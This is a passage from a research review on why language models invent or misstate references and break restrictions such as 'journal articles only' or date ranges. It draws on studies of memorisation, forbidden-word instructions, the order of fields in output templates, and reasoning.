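A model can mistake recognising a name for remembering a particular fact about it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, it answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. It declined to answer when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

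When a user asks this model a question, internal features that lead to a refusal are active by default. Features that respond to familiar names suppress them. Karpathy's name activated these familiar-name features, though less strongly than Michael Jordan's did. When researchers weakened these features enough, the model also declined to name a paper by Karpathy. The interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity, so they probably reveal only part of the mechanism.

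The same mechanism could explain some wrong references. A request for papers on diffusion models contains no unfamiliar name, so nothing in it would trigger a refusal. The model then writes a famous title, which it also recognises, and continues to a page range it does not remember. If the signal reflects how familiar the paper is rather than how well the model remembers each field, it would make the model more likely to write a number than to leave the field empty. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation on references.

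### How much of the guessing comes from pretraining?

Niimi attributes false references partly to reinforcement learning that penalises "I don't know". If this penalty were the main cause, a base model should make far fewer errors than the same model after further training. Chen and colleagues made this comparison with two versions of Qwen3-30B, and the table shows the share of fields each version got right.

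| Field | Lists of 5: base | Lists of 5: instruction-tuned | Lists of 15: base | Lists of 15: instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 57.1% | 55.2% | 32.5% | 34.4% |
| Authors | 19.2% | 15.5% | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Year | 51.9% | 47.3% | 34.0% | 33.8% |
| Venue | 38.9% | 33.0% | 26.6% | 25.9% |
| DOI | 27.7% | 33.3% | 17.7% | 20.2% |
| All five fields | 5.0% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 3.1% |

In lists of 15 references, the error rates of the base and instruction-tuned versions differ by no more than 2.5 percentage points in any field, and Chen and colleagues call the differences negligible. The base version got the venue wrong in 73.4% of its references, and the instruction-tuned version in 74.1%. Pretraining alone was therefore enough to produce nearly all the errors in this model.

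The differences are larger in lists of five, where the instruction-tuned version was 5.9 points less accurate on venues and 5.6 points more accurate on DOIs. Each version produced about 2,000 references in these lists, but many may be repeats because the researchers requested the same 50 topics in eight citation styles. Later training may have made this model slightly worse at some fields and better at others, but it did not make it worse overall.

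These results are consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument that errors begin in pretraining and that later training fails to remove them. They don't show that rewards for guessing cause this failure, because limited memory would produce similar figures.

The comparison also measures only how often each version was right, not how often it would have left a field empty. Two models could have the same accuracy even if one wrote a number for every forgotten page range and the other left most of them out. A more direct test would give both versions the same partly written records, allow empty fields, and measure the probability of an empty string at each field. If later training lowered that probability for details the model does not remember, rewards for guessing would be a likely cause. If the probability was already close to zero in the base model, the habit of guessing would come from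 pretraining.

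## Why does a memorised answer win over an explicit instruction?

An instruction to list only journal articles makes conference papers less probable, but it does not remove them from the model's weights. If a conference paper was very probable to begin with, it can remain the most probable choice. Experiments with quotations and single words show this competition between instructions and memorised answers. In a reading list, the order of the fields probably weakens the restriction further, because the model names a paper before it gives the venue.

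### Famous quotations with a different ending

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues held a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, and reported the results in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). One winning entry was Memo Trap, by Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu. A typical item asks the model for a quotation that ends in the word "heavy" and supplies the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". The test compares the probability the model assigns to "heavy" with the probability it assigns to "fonder", the usual ending. It has 936 items, and guessing would score 50%.

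Most families of models scored lower as their training compute increased. GPT-4 scored below 50%, and below every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between a model's pretraining and the prompt's instructions, with larger models relying more on pretraining. This fits Carlini and colleagues' finding that larger models memorise more of their training text.

Most of the models in the contest had no training beyond pretraining, so nobody had taught them to follow instructions. But such training did not always help. In another winning task, models had to repeat a sentence with a small mistake in it, and larger models corrected the mistake more often. This trend was stronger in two model families that developers had trained further using human ratings.

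Memo Trap may also exaggerate the problem, because a model that writes "fonder" could be starting a longer sentence that still ends correctly, such as "fonder and the suitcase heavy".

At least one newer model still gives a memorised ending more often than the one requested. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small instruction-trained model. When asked for a different ending, it gave the memorised one in 66.7% of cases and the requested one in 30.0%. Without a conflicting request, it always gave the memorised ending, so the instruction changed about a third of its answers.

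Lou and colleagues also changed the balance between memory and prompt by editing the model's hidden state. They calculated the difference between its average hidden state on factual questions and on the same questions after a false passage. They could then add or subtract this difference while the model read a new prompt. When they shifted the state towards the prompt, the model gave the requested ending in Memo Trap 53.3% of the time, up from 30.0%.

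The same shift raised Llama's scores on two tests of explicit rules about format and content by only 1.4 and 0.4 percentage points. A restriction on venues is more like these rules than like a false passage, so a general preference for memory over the prompt may be only part of the problem.

### How a forbidden word gets through

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) measured how the strength of a model's habit affects whether it follows an instruction. Rana tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 2,500 prompts that each have one natural one-word answer, such as "The capital of France is", which leads to "Paris". Each prompt had two versions. One asked for a single English word, and the other added a ban: "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer." Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the ban, or 40,000 in total.

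The version without the ban shows how strongly the model favours the word. Rana calls this measure semantic pressure, or P0:

P0 = Σᵥ P(v) × P(the word ends after v)

Here v stands for each spelling of the word, such as "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS". The second factor excludes longer words such as "Parisian". P0 is therefore the probability that the model would begin its answer with the forbidden word if nobody had forbidden it.

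Rana then fitted a curve to the 40,000 answers:

violation probability = sigmoid(−2.95 + 2.76 × P0), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

For a word with a P0 of 0.1, the expression in brackets is −2.95 + 0.276 = −2.674, giving a violation probability of about 6%. For a P0 of 0.9, it is −0.466, giving about 39%. The table compares the curve with what the model did.

| P0 | Prompts | Observed violations | Curve at the middle of the range |
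|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% | 6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% | 11% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% | 17% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% | 27% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 43.9% | 39% |

The ban failed more often when the habit was stronger, but the model's output still complied most of the time in every range. P0 predicts average violation rates much better than the rate for an individual prompt, since prompts with nearly the same P0 had very different violation rates.

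### What happens in the last layers

To see where the ban takes effect, Rana compared prompts on which the model's most probable answer broke the ban with prompts on which it did not. Where P0 was at least 0.8, the ban lowered the forbidden word's probability by an average of 0.90 when the answer complied and by 0.19 when it did not. Part of this gap follows from how compliance is defined, because a word whose probability has fallen so far cannot be the most probable answer.

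The model has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Rana applied its final output step to the hidden state after each layer to estimate roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. Up to layer 21, the forbidden word had almost no probability, with or without the ban. Its probability then rose sharply, peaking around layer 25 and falling again when the model obeyed, but continuing to rise when it failed.

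Each layer contains an attention step and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's state separately. Rana calculated how much each part added to the forbidden word's score, which the model later converts into a probability. In the last layer, for prompts with a high P0, the feed-forward network added 12.4 points when the model disobeyed and 9.7 when it obeyed. Attention subtracted 0.8 points when the model disobeyed and 1.2 when it obeyed. Even when the model obeyed, therefore, the feed-forward network raised the memorised word's score by much more than attention lowered it.

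These comparisons do not show what causes a failure, so Rana also ran a patching test on 250 prompts. While the model processed a prompt with the ban, Rana replaced its hidden state at the answer position in one layer with the state from the version without the ban. Up to layer 17, this changed almost nothing. In prompts where the model had obeyed, replacing the state at layer 26 raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24. In prompts where the model had failed, replacing the state at layer 24 lowered the probability by 0.15.

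The effect was even larger at layer 27, at 0.38 for the obeyed prompts, but this is not informative because layer 27 is the last layer, so the replacement just reproduces the answer without the ban. The results for failures also depend on the sample. Rana took equal numbers of prompts from each range of P0, although 70% of all failures had a P0 of at least 0.8. This gave failures with a low P0, in which the ban usually made the word more probable, more weight than they had in the full data.

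### Does mentioning the word cause the failure?

The model usually attends more to "Paris" than to "Do not", but this can't explain why it fails, because Rana found the pattern in 92.6% of successes and 89.6% of failures. The first version of the paper did not include this comparison.

Most failures happened because the ban was too weak. In 39.9% of failures, it reduced the banned word's probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to keep the word out, and in about a third it had little effect. Mentioning a word can also make it more probable, which happened in 27.2% of failures and 12.8% of successes.

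### From a forbidden word to a forbidden venue

Banning a word in one small model is only an analogy for banning a type of venue, because "Paris" is a single known word, while "journal articles only" excludes many conferences and preprint servers under many names. Niimi's prompt also never mentions conferences or preprints, so it could not have made them more probable by naming them.

Rana's numbers do not carry over either. Even with a P0 of 1, Rana's curve gives a violation probability of only 45%, well below GPT-5.2's rate of 74.8% without reasoning. The general pattern may still apply, in which case the restriction should fail more often when a model would more readily name a conference paper without it.

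Models obey some bans almost perfectly. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models formatting instructions alongside extra tasks, such as a mathematics problem. The models obeyed bans on particular words at or near 100% of the time. They failed far more often to follow instructions about the end of an answer, and DeepSeek-V3.1's success at adding a required closing phrase fell by 50 percentage points. Each type of instruction had only six examples, so the individual figures are rough.

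Mittal suggests that models keep to a ban because they can apply it at every token, whereas a required ending comes only after a long answer. Another likely reason is that the banned words were not the natural answers to the questions. In Rana's terms, their P0 was low, and Qwen also rarely broke bans on low-P0 words.

In Mittal's tests, adding a reminder at the end of the prompt and a heading that marked the instruction as important raised compliance to between 90% and 100%. The versions with a reminder also left out the writing task that originally came with the instruction, so some of the gain may come from the model having less to do. Niimi's prompt ends by repeating that the output must be valid JSON, a structured data format, with all fields filled in, but it does not repeat the restriction to journals.

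### Instructions that go against other habits

Habits other than repeating memorised text can also make a model fail to follow an instruction. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, with instructions that oppose what models usually learn from examples of good answers. One instruction is to answer ten easy questions and get exactly five right. Others are to write code without comments or to give advice without lists or paragraphs.

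The table shows the English scores of two versions of Qwen3-235B. One answers at once and the other reasons first.

| Type of instruction | Answers at once | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Give deliberately wrong answers | 21.9 | 58.4 |
| Use an unusual format | 21.7 | 57.9 |
| Answer from a passage that contains a false claim | 51.9 | 68.5 |
| Write code without comments | 85.4 | 79.7 |
| Notice that a question is faulty | 34.8 | 5.9 |
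| All eight types | 40.3 | 54.2 |

The version that answers without reasoning ranked fifth on IFEval, a standard test of instructions such as length limits, but fifteenth on these questions. It did best at writing code without comments, where it can apply the ban each time a comment might begin. It did badly when it had to plan a set of right and wrong answers. Reasoning did not help with every type of instruction, and the reasoning version almost never pointed out a faulty question.

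Models could often produce an acceptable answer even if they usually didn't. When Zhang and colleagues took the best of 32 attempts at each question, four of five models scored close to 90 or higher. They attribute the failures to habits learned in fine-tuning, but they did not test models that had only been pretrained, so they cannot tell whether the habits come from fine-tuning or pretraining.

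Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, separated obedience from ability in a study from July 2026. They gave five sizes of Qwen3.5, with thinking switched off, familiar tasks with unfamiliar instructions. The models had to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to a sum. The failure rate counts only questions that the model could answer normally:

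failure rate = number answered correctly under both instructions / number answered correctly under the normal instruction

"Correctly" here means with the ordinary right answer, which the unusual instruction rules out. The table gives the average over three wordings for one dataset of each kind.

| Size (billions of weights) | Choose a wrong option | Report the opposite sentiment | Double the answer |
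|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 95.7% | 97.7% | 60.7% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 94.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 | 80.7% | 32.5% | 19.9% |
| 9 | 25.1% | 57.3% | 5.2% |
| 27 | 4.2% | 2.4% | 17.7% |

The smallest models nearly always gave the usual answer in the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks. The largest model usually followed the instruction, although it did worse than the 9-billion-parameter model at doubling. The two smallest models solved fewer than one in ten of the sums, so their failure rates in the last column are based on very few problems.

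The results for the mid-sized models are harder to interpret. A model that chose at random among four options would fail 25% of the time, about as often as the 9-billion-parameter model did. On the sentiment task, that model's failure rate also varied greatly with wording, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across the three wordings.

Larger models did better in this study but worse in the 2023 contest. The most likely reason is that every Qwen3.5 model was trained to follow instructions, while most of the contest's models were not. The tasks also differ, because doubling a number does not require a model to suppress a memorised sentence.

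If a model with 27 billion weights can usually give the opposite of its normal answer without reasoning, an inability to follow instructions that oppose a habit probably doesn't fully explain why GPT-5.2 lists conference papers. However, the instruction in the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks applied to the next token, whereas in a reference the model writes several fields before it reaches the one the restriction mentions.

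### The title comes before the journal

The following explanation is an inference from the wording of Niimi's prompt. Niimi neither proposes it nor tests it.

The template puts the title before the journal. Once the model has written the Informer paper's authors and title, it can't delete the title, leave the journal field empty or add a note. If no journal version exists, the model can only name the AAAI conference, which violates the restriction, or name a journal, which misstates the venue. The restriction can therefore work only if it influences the choice of paper before the model writes the title.

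We can divide a violation into these two steps:

P(violation) = P(naming a conference paper or preprint) × P(giving its true type of venue)

If violations and distortions do not overlap, their sum is the share of records that named a conference paper or preprint. Without reasoning, that share was about 80% for GPT-5.2 and 73% for Gemini 3 Flash. Both models gave the true venue type for more than 90% of those papers, so naming such a paper usually led to a violation.

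A model that applied the restriction in time would choose papers roughly like this:

P(paper | topic, journals only) ∝ P(paper | topic) × P(published in a journal | paper)

Suppose a model is nine times as likely to name a certain conference paper as a certain journal article. From memory, it would give the conference paper a 2% chance of being in a journal and the article a 98% chance. If it combined these chances with how likely it is to name each one, it would choose the article 84% of the time, since 0.98 / (9 × 0.02 + 0.98) ≈ 0.84. If it ignored the chances of being in a journal, it would choose the conference paper 90% of the time.

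Without reasoning, the model has to combine these factors before it writes the first author's name, so in effect it must recall where a paper appeared before naming it. Recalling the venue is easier once the title is in the text, but then it is too late to choose another paper. A model that reasons can check a candidate paper's venue before it starts the answer.

The restriction could still have some effect at the start, because the model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything. GPT-5.2 did name some journal articles without reasoning. The claim is only that the field order makes the restriction harder to follow.

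*Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) supports part of this explanation. It points out that a model writes a field's name before its value, so the name influences the value. In Niimi's format, the model writes the field name "journal" just after the title, so that name can affect the venue but not the choice of paper.

*Thinking Out of Order* (2026) provides less direct evidence from diffusion language models, which do not have to write from left to right. When the answer came first in the output, accuracy on one set of addition and subtraction problems stopped improving at about 55%. The models chose their answers too early, and later steps could not correct them.

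### Putting the journal first

Researchers could test the explanation by repeating Niimi's request with reasoning turned off and the journal field moved to the beginning of each record. The model would then write the venue before any other field had narrowed the choice of paper. If it wrote *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, every later field would depend on that name.

A fall in violations alone would not confirm the explanation, because the model might write the name of a journal and then add the title of a famous conference paper, replacing a violation with a distortion. The share of records that describe real journal articles matters more, and it was only about 12% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. If this share rose substantially, the original field order was probably part of the problem. If distortions rose instead, field order affects only which error the model makes. If the model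 wrote "NeurIPS" in the first field, something other than field order must be the cause.

The experiment would also need a control, because any change to the template might affect the answers. Researchers could move the title ahead of the authors and leave the journal where it was. If that helped as much as moving the journal, the journal's position would not explain the improvement.

With an open model, researchers could also examine the two steps separately. They would supply the authors and title of a known conference paper and measure the probability of its true venue with and without the restriction. If that probability hardly changed, the restriction would have little influence once the paper is chosen.

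### Other possible explanations

The word "famous" favours conference papers and may matter more than the order of the fields. A model that gives more weight to "famous" than to "journal" would list conference papers whatever the field order. Some of Niimi's topics, such as speculative decoding and constitutional AI, are also narrow and recent, so there may be few well-known journal articles to list. Niimi does not report violations by topic, so it is unclear how much these topics contribute.

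The model may also interpret "journal" loosely. Many people use the word for any publication that contains papers, and Google Scholar's downloadable records put the NeurIPS proceedings, and sometimes arXiv, in a field called "journal". A model that learned from such records could treat NeurIPS as a journal. This explains the conference papers better than the preprints, because the prompt also asked for peer-reviewed work. GPT-5.2 listed far fewer conference papers when it reasoned, so it can apply the stricter meaning, although reasoning may be what leads it to do so.

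Changing one part of the prompt at a time would help distinguish between these explanations. The table shows how the share of real journal articles should change if each explanation were the main one.

| Main cause | Journal field first | "Famous" removed | Conferences and preprints explicitly excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field order | Rises | Little change | Little change |
| The word "famous" | Little change | Rises | Little change |
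| A loose reading of "journal" | Little change | Little change | Rises |

Excluding conferences by name is risky because mentioning a forbidden word sometimes makes a model more likely to produce it, as Rana found. The problem may also have more than one cause, so researchers should test the changes together as well as separately.

The positions of the violations in the list of ten could also help identify the cause, without a new experiment. Violations should become more common towards the end if the model runs out of journal articles, but should be common from the first entry if field order is the main cause. An early conference paper might also make the model more likely to list others. In another task from the 2023 contest, all the models did poorly when told to end a simple alternating pattern of letters unexpectedly.

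## Why are limits on dates obeyed when limits on venues are not?

Models without a reasoning step obey some restrictions on references, such as limits on dates. When Zhao and colleagues told four models to cite only work from a certain range of years, at most 2.6% of the references had a year outside it. But few of the references matched a real publication, and the models often put an allowed year on a paper that does not exist.

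### Five versions of the same request

The test used 144 questions about what evidence supports a claim, divided equally among six groups of fields from computing to the humanities. Each model wrote a short academic paragraph and a list of references, with no search tool and at a temperature of 0, so the software always picked the most probable token. The researchers gave every question in five versions, which produced 17,443 references:

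- The plain version asked for five references.
- The date version added a strict range of publication years. Every range ended in 2025, and the median range covered five years.
- The survey version asked for eight references, grouped into three or four approaches.
- The non-disclosure version told the model not to claim access to documents from its training, a rule that some commercial writing tools have.
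- The combined version included all three instructions and asked for eight references.

The table shows the share of references that a program confirmed as existing. The last column gives the share of references in the date version whose year is outside the range.

| Model | Plain | Date | Survey | Non-disclosure | Combined | Outside the range (date version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 34.9% | 10.6% | 1.5% |
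| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% | 17.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 0.8% | 2.6% |

With the date limit, GPT-4o wrote 720 references, of which the program confirmed only about 14. Asking for more references did not have the same effect. Claude Sonnet did better in the survey version than in the plain one, perhaps because it could choose well-known papers for each approach. Qwen did much worse.

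The models did not write noticeably shorter lists when few real papers fit the request. In the combined version, they still wrote between 7.4 and 8 references per answer. Qwen produced about 1,090 references, and the program confirmed roughly one of them.

### What the program could confirm

The program looked up each reference in Crossref and Semantic Scholar, two databases of research publications, and scored the closest match:

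score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

Each part is scored from 0 to 1. The year scores 1 if exact, 0.5 if one year off, and 0 otherwise. A reference counts as existing if its score is at least 0.85, as fabricated if it is below 0.60, and as unresolved in between.

The program labelled between 36% and 61% of each model's references in each version "unresolved". Zhao and colleagues checked 100 references by hand and agreed with 31 of 32 "existing" labels and 29 of 33 "fabricated" ones, but with only 15 of 35 "unresolved" ones. Of the other 20, 16 were fabricated and four were real. The true fabrication rates are therefore probably higher than those based on the program's labels. When the researchers redistributed the unresolved references in these proportions, the direction of the restrictions' effects did not change.

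The formula penalizes a wrong year much more than a wrong venue. A wrong venue lowers the score by at most 0.05, so a conference paper listed under a journal could still count as existing. A wrong year can lower it by 0.15. Suppose a model takes a real paper from 2017 and dates it 2021 to fit the range. If everything else is right, the score is 0.85 and the reference just passes. If a wrong co-author also lowers the author score to 0.75, the total is 0.80 and the reference is unresolved. Some of the drop in existing references could therefore come from real papers with changed dates.

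The rise in fabricated references suggests that this was not the main cause. A reference with a real paper's exact title scores at least 0.60 if the program finds the paper, so a wrong date alone can't make it count as fabricated. With the date limit, Claude Sonnet's share of existing references fell by 26.2 percentage points, while fabricated references rose by 19.0 points and unresolved ones by 7.1. For GPT-4o, existing references fell by 21.6 points, while fabricated ones rose by 17.0 and unresolved ones by 4.5. These are net changes, so larger changes in both directions may have partly cancelled out, but the simplest reading is that both models mostly replaced real papers with invented ones.

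### Books by an author, with one more condition

An invented paper has no true date, so the low violation rates can only show whether the years the models wrote met the limit. An older test, *KITAB* (Abdin, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2023), checked true dates. It asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 for an author's books that met a further condition, such as Toni Morrison's books from 1970 to 1980. The test covers 611 authors, with 8,239 requests that add one condition and 4,750 that add two. The models had to give a short reason before each title, which allowed some reasoning, but they did not have to fill in a year.

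Abdin and colleagues measured how narrow a condition is by its constrainedness:

constrainedness = 1 − S/N

Here N is the number of books by the author and S is the number that meet the condition. *KITAB* lists 31 titles by Gabriel García Márquez, and two, *Love in the Time of Cholera* and *The Fragrance of Guava*, end in "a", so the constrainedness of that condition is 1 − 2/31, or about 0.94. A condition that all of an author's books meet has a constrainedness of 0.

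The table shows GPT-4's results from memory with one added condition. The last three columns divide up the titles it listed.

| Condition | Average constrainedness | Not by the author | By the author, meets the condition | By the author, breaks the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title starts with a given letter | 0.90 | 41% | 50% | 9% |
| Title ends with a given letter | 0.89 | 23% | 23% | 54% |
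| Title has a given number of words | 0.53 | 21% | 61% | 17% |
| Title contains a person's name | 0.77 | 36% | 41% | 23% |
| Title contains no person's name | 0.23 | 32% | 57% | 10% |
| Title contains a city's name | 0.92 | 12% | 77% | 11% |
| Title contains no city's name | 0.08 | 36% | 59% | 5% |
| Published in a given range of years | 0.80 | 21% | 46% | 33% |

A third of the titles GPT-4 listed under a date limit were by the right author but from the wrong years. If we exclude titles by other people, the share is 42% (0.33 / 0.79). By contrast, Zhao and colleagues found near-perfect obedience with date ranges of similar length, usually about five years in both tests.

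GPT-4 could compare dates it was given. When Abdin and colleagues supplied one title with its date, it always judged correctly whether the date met the condition. When they supplied all of an author's books with dates, only 10% of the titles it chose broke the limit. When it answered from memory, it either did not recall the dates or did not use them.

Errors in *KITAB* may explain part of the 33%. Its list for García Márquez dates *The Autumn of the Patriarch* to 2008, but the novel first appeared in 1975, so a model that used the correct date would have lost points.

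The three main results therefore measure different things:

| Study | Restriction | What counted as breaking it | Share that broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niimi, without reasoning | Journal articles only | The model listed the paper as a conference paper or preprint | 66–75% |
| Zhao and colleagues | A range of years | The model wrote a year outside the range | 0.1–2.6% |
| Abdin and colleagues, GPT-4 from memory | A range of years | The book's true date was outside the range | 33% |

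Models can write an acceptable year much more reliably than they can name a work from that year.

### Narrow conditions and famous authors

How often a model breaks a condition does not depend only on how narrow the condition is. Conditions on the first and last letters of a title are almost equally narrow, but GPT-4 broke the last-letter condition six times as often. Abdin and colleagues explain that a model must plan several tokens ahead to end a title with a certain letter. A journal-only request poses a similar difficulty, because the model names the paper before the venue. GPT-4 was also worse at judging the last letter of a single title (80% correct) than the first (96%), so planning may not be the only cause.

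The first-letter condition also shows that a model can obey a limit by giving inaccurate answers. GPT-4 rarely listed one of the author's books with the wrong first letter, but 41% of the titles it gave were not by the author, the highest share for any condition. The date limit in the newer test similarly led to papers that had acceptable years but that the program could not find.

Abdin and colleagues estimated an author's popularity from the number of pages linked to the author's entry in Wikidata, a public database. Both models listed many wrong titles for authors with fewer than about ten links. Above that, the share of wrong titles fell quickly and then levelled off. But the models did not clearly meet the added condition more often for popular authors. Frequent mentions in the training text seem to help a model name real books, but not select the ones that meet the condition.

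Two later studies repeated the test on newer models. In one, which added two conditions, 34% of the titles GPT-4 listed from memory met both, as did 54% of those it listed when given the author's full list of books. The best results in *Eureka* (2024) were 44% from memory, by Llama 3.1 405B, and 73% with the list, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) tested five models with one added condition. When given the list of books, the models answered correctly between 84.7% and 94.0% of the time. From memory, only 19.3% to 53.7% of their answers were correct, and the best model, GPT-4o, found only 20.3% of the books it should have listed. These models were much better at checking a condition than at recalling the books that meet it. Neither study covers a model from 2026, and their overall scores combine dates with the other conditions.

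### Is a year easier to change than a venue?

None of these studies explains why models follow limits on dates better than limits on venues. One possible reason is that a model associates a famous paper closely with its venue but only loosely with its year. A date limit would then be easier to follow than a request for journals only, because it would conflict with a weaker association.

Niimi's results offer some support. GPT-4.1's accuracy on venues rose with citation count, while its accuracy on years hardly did. GPT-5.2 without reasoning rarely listed a conference paper under a journal.

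Other evidence suggests that models often remember years well. Adıgüzel and Çeler (2026), in *Accuracy and Error Patterns of References Generated by Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 300 references on endodontics, the branch of dentistry that includes root canal treatment. The year was wrong in 2.7% of GPT-5's references and 1.3% of Claude's, while the journal was wrong in 26.7% and 4.0%. The researchers used the public web interfaces and found only two fabricated references, so the models may have searched the web rather than relied on memory. The figures also do not measure how readily a model would change a correct year to satisfy a request.

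The rise in fabricated papers is harder to reconcile with the explanation. If Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o met the date limits mostly by inventing papers, those papers had no true year to recall or alter. Poor recall of publication years could explain the real papers with false dates, but probably not most of the compliance.

The wording of the restriction may matter more. A range from 2021 to 2025 allows only five values, and the model can write any of them without information about the paper. "Journal articles only" names no acceptable venues, so the model must recall a journal's name and identify it as a journal, while the venues of famous conference papers are already well memorized.

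### Other differences between the tests

Differences between the models probably explain little. All four models in the date test obeyed the limit, including one with only 8 billion weights, so the task does not seem to require a very capable model. Niimi used newer models and a temperature of 1.0. That temperature adds some variation but is unlikely to make rare violations common.

The two tests differed more in their topics. Niimi deliberately chose topics in which conference papers outnumber journal articles. Only 24 of the 144 questions in the date test came from computing, and a journal-only request would have excluded few papers in medicine or the social sciences. Niimi also asked for "famous" papers, which the date test did not.

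The paragraph before the reference list may also have helped the model obey the date limits. If that paragraph cited papers by author and year, as academic writing often does, the model wrote each year before the title, so the year could influence which paper it chose. In the list, the title came before the year, just as it came before the journal in Niimi's format. Field order could therefore explain the difference between dates and venues only if the paragraph had already set the years.

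Zhao and colleagues do not report how many references in the plain version already fell within the date range. If most did, a low violation rate would be weak evidence that the models obeyed the limit. But the sharp fall in references that exist suggests that the limit changed the answers, since the models could otherwise have given the same papers again.

A range ending in 2025 also excludes many of the papers that models remember best. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found that references matching a real paper averaged 11.7 years old, compared with 10.5 for the others. The audit's higher fabrication rate for recent work fits this, although its matching score gives the year a weight of 20% and may have rejected some references to real papers because their dates were wrong. The lack of well-remembered recent papers can explain why so few of the references were real, but not why the models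 gave years within the range. A journal-only request in computer science also excludes famous papers, but models without reasoning still listed them.

Limits on venues may also lead models to name the wrong journal more often. In one version of their prompt, Adıgüzel and Çeler asked for references indexed in PubMed, a database of medical research. The journal was wrong in 24% of those references, compared with 13% for a simple request. The difference could be chance, because each version produced only 100 references, in groups of five, and the overall accuracy score did not fall. The researchers do not report how many of the journals were in PubMed.

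Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, studied 36 documents from four AI systems and also found more invalid or inconsistent references under stricter citation requirements. Their result does not separate the effect of limits on dates from that of limits on venues.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could give one model both kinds of restriction on the same topics, with reasoning off and the same output format. They would first ask for papers without a restriction and look up the true year and venue of each. If the model names 20 real papers on a topic and five appeared in journals, the researchers could choose a range of years that also contains five, so that both restrictions have a constrainedness of 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. They should use older ranges too, so that the acceptable papers include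 famous ones.

They would then record the dates and venues the model wrote, along with the true ones. If the written years complied but the true dates often did not, the model would be obeying the date limit only in the years it wrote, not in the papers it chose. If it chose real papers from the right years but still listed conference papers under the journal limit, dates would influence its choice of papers more than venues do. If the difference disappeared once both restrictions were equally narrow, the topics and date ranges in the earlier studies would be the likely cause.

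A second comparison would change how the prompt states each restriction. One version could name the acceptable journals, just as a range of years gives the acceptable years. Another could replace the range with "after the release of ChatGPT", so that the model has to work out the year. If naming the journals greatly reduced violations and removing the years increased them, the main reason models obey date limits more often would be that those limits supply the acceptable answers.

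To test whether a model remembers venues more firmly than years, researchers could give an open model a famous conference paper's title and authors, choosing a paper it cites correctly without restrictions. They would measure how much the probability of the true year falls under a date limit that excludes it, and how much the probability of the true venue falls under a journal-only limit. If the year's probability fell much more, even when the prompt named the acceptable journals, the model's memory of the venue would be firmer. If both fell equally, weaker memory for years could not explain why models obey limits on dates but not on venues.

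## What changes when the model reasons before answering?

A model that reasons first can reject a conference paper before it starts the list. In Niimi's test, reasoning made both models much less likely to list papers that weren't published in journals. But when they did list one, they were much more likely to give it a false journal.

### Checking papers before listing them

When a model reasons before answering, it can name the Informer paper, note that it appeared at a conference, and choose a survey from a journal instead. Without reasoning, the model has already named the paper in its answer by the time it gets to the venue, so it is too late to choose another.

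Models trained to reason check themselves more often. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), they corrected themselves in about 21–55% of responses, compared with 3–15% for similar models without this training. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) describes Qwen3 models checking dates and institutions in their reasoning before judging whether a text contained errors. Neither study tested models on choosing papers by venue.

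A check like this works only if the model can recall the venue. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage leading up to it. The models failed to recall many stored facts when asked directly. With reasoning, models trained to reason recalled 40–65% of these, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. This supports the view that GPT-5.2's additional journal articles were already in its weights.

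Reasoning helped most with obscure facts. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 percentage points for rarely visited Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points for popular ones. Reasoning might similarly help models recall journal articles that are less famous than the leading conference papers.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning helps with simple facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning. When it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the researchers gave it the related facts from its earlier reasoning but left out the answer. Recalling some facts therefore makes related ones easier to retrieve.

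Extra computation also helps, whatever the reasoning contains. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a set of difficult questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%.

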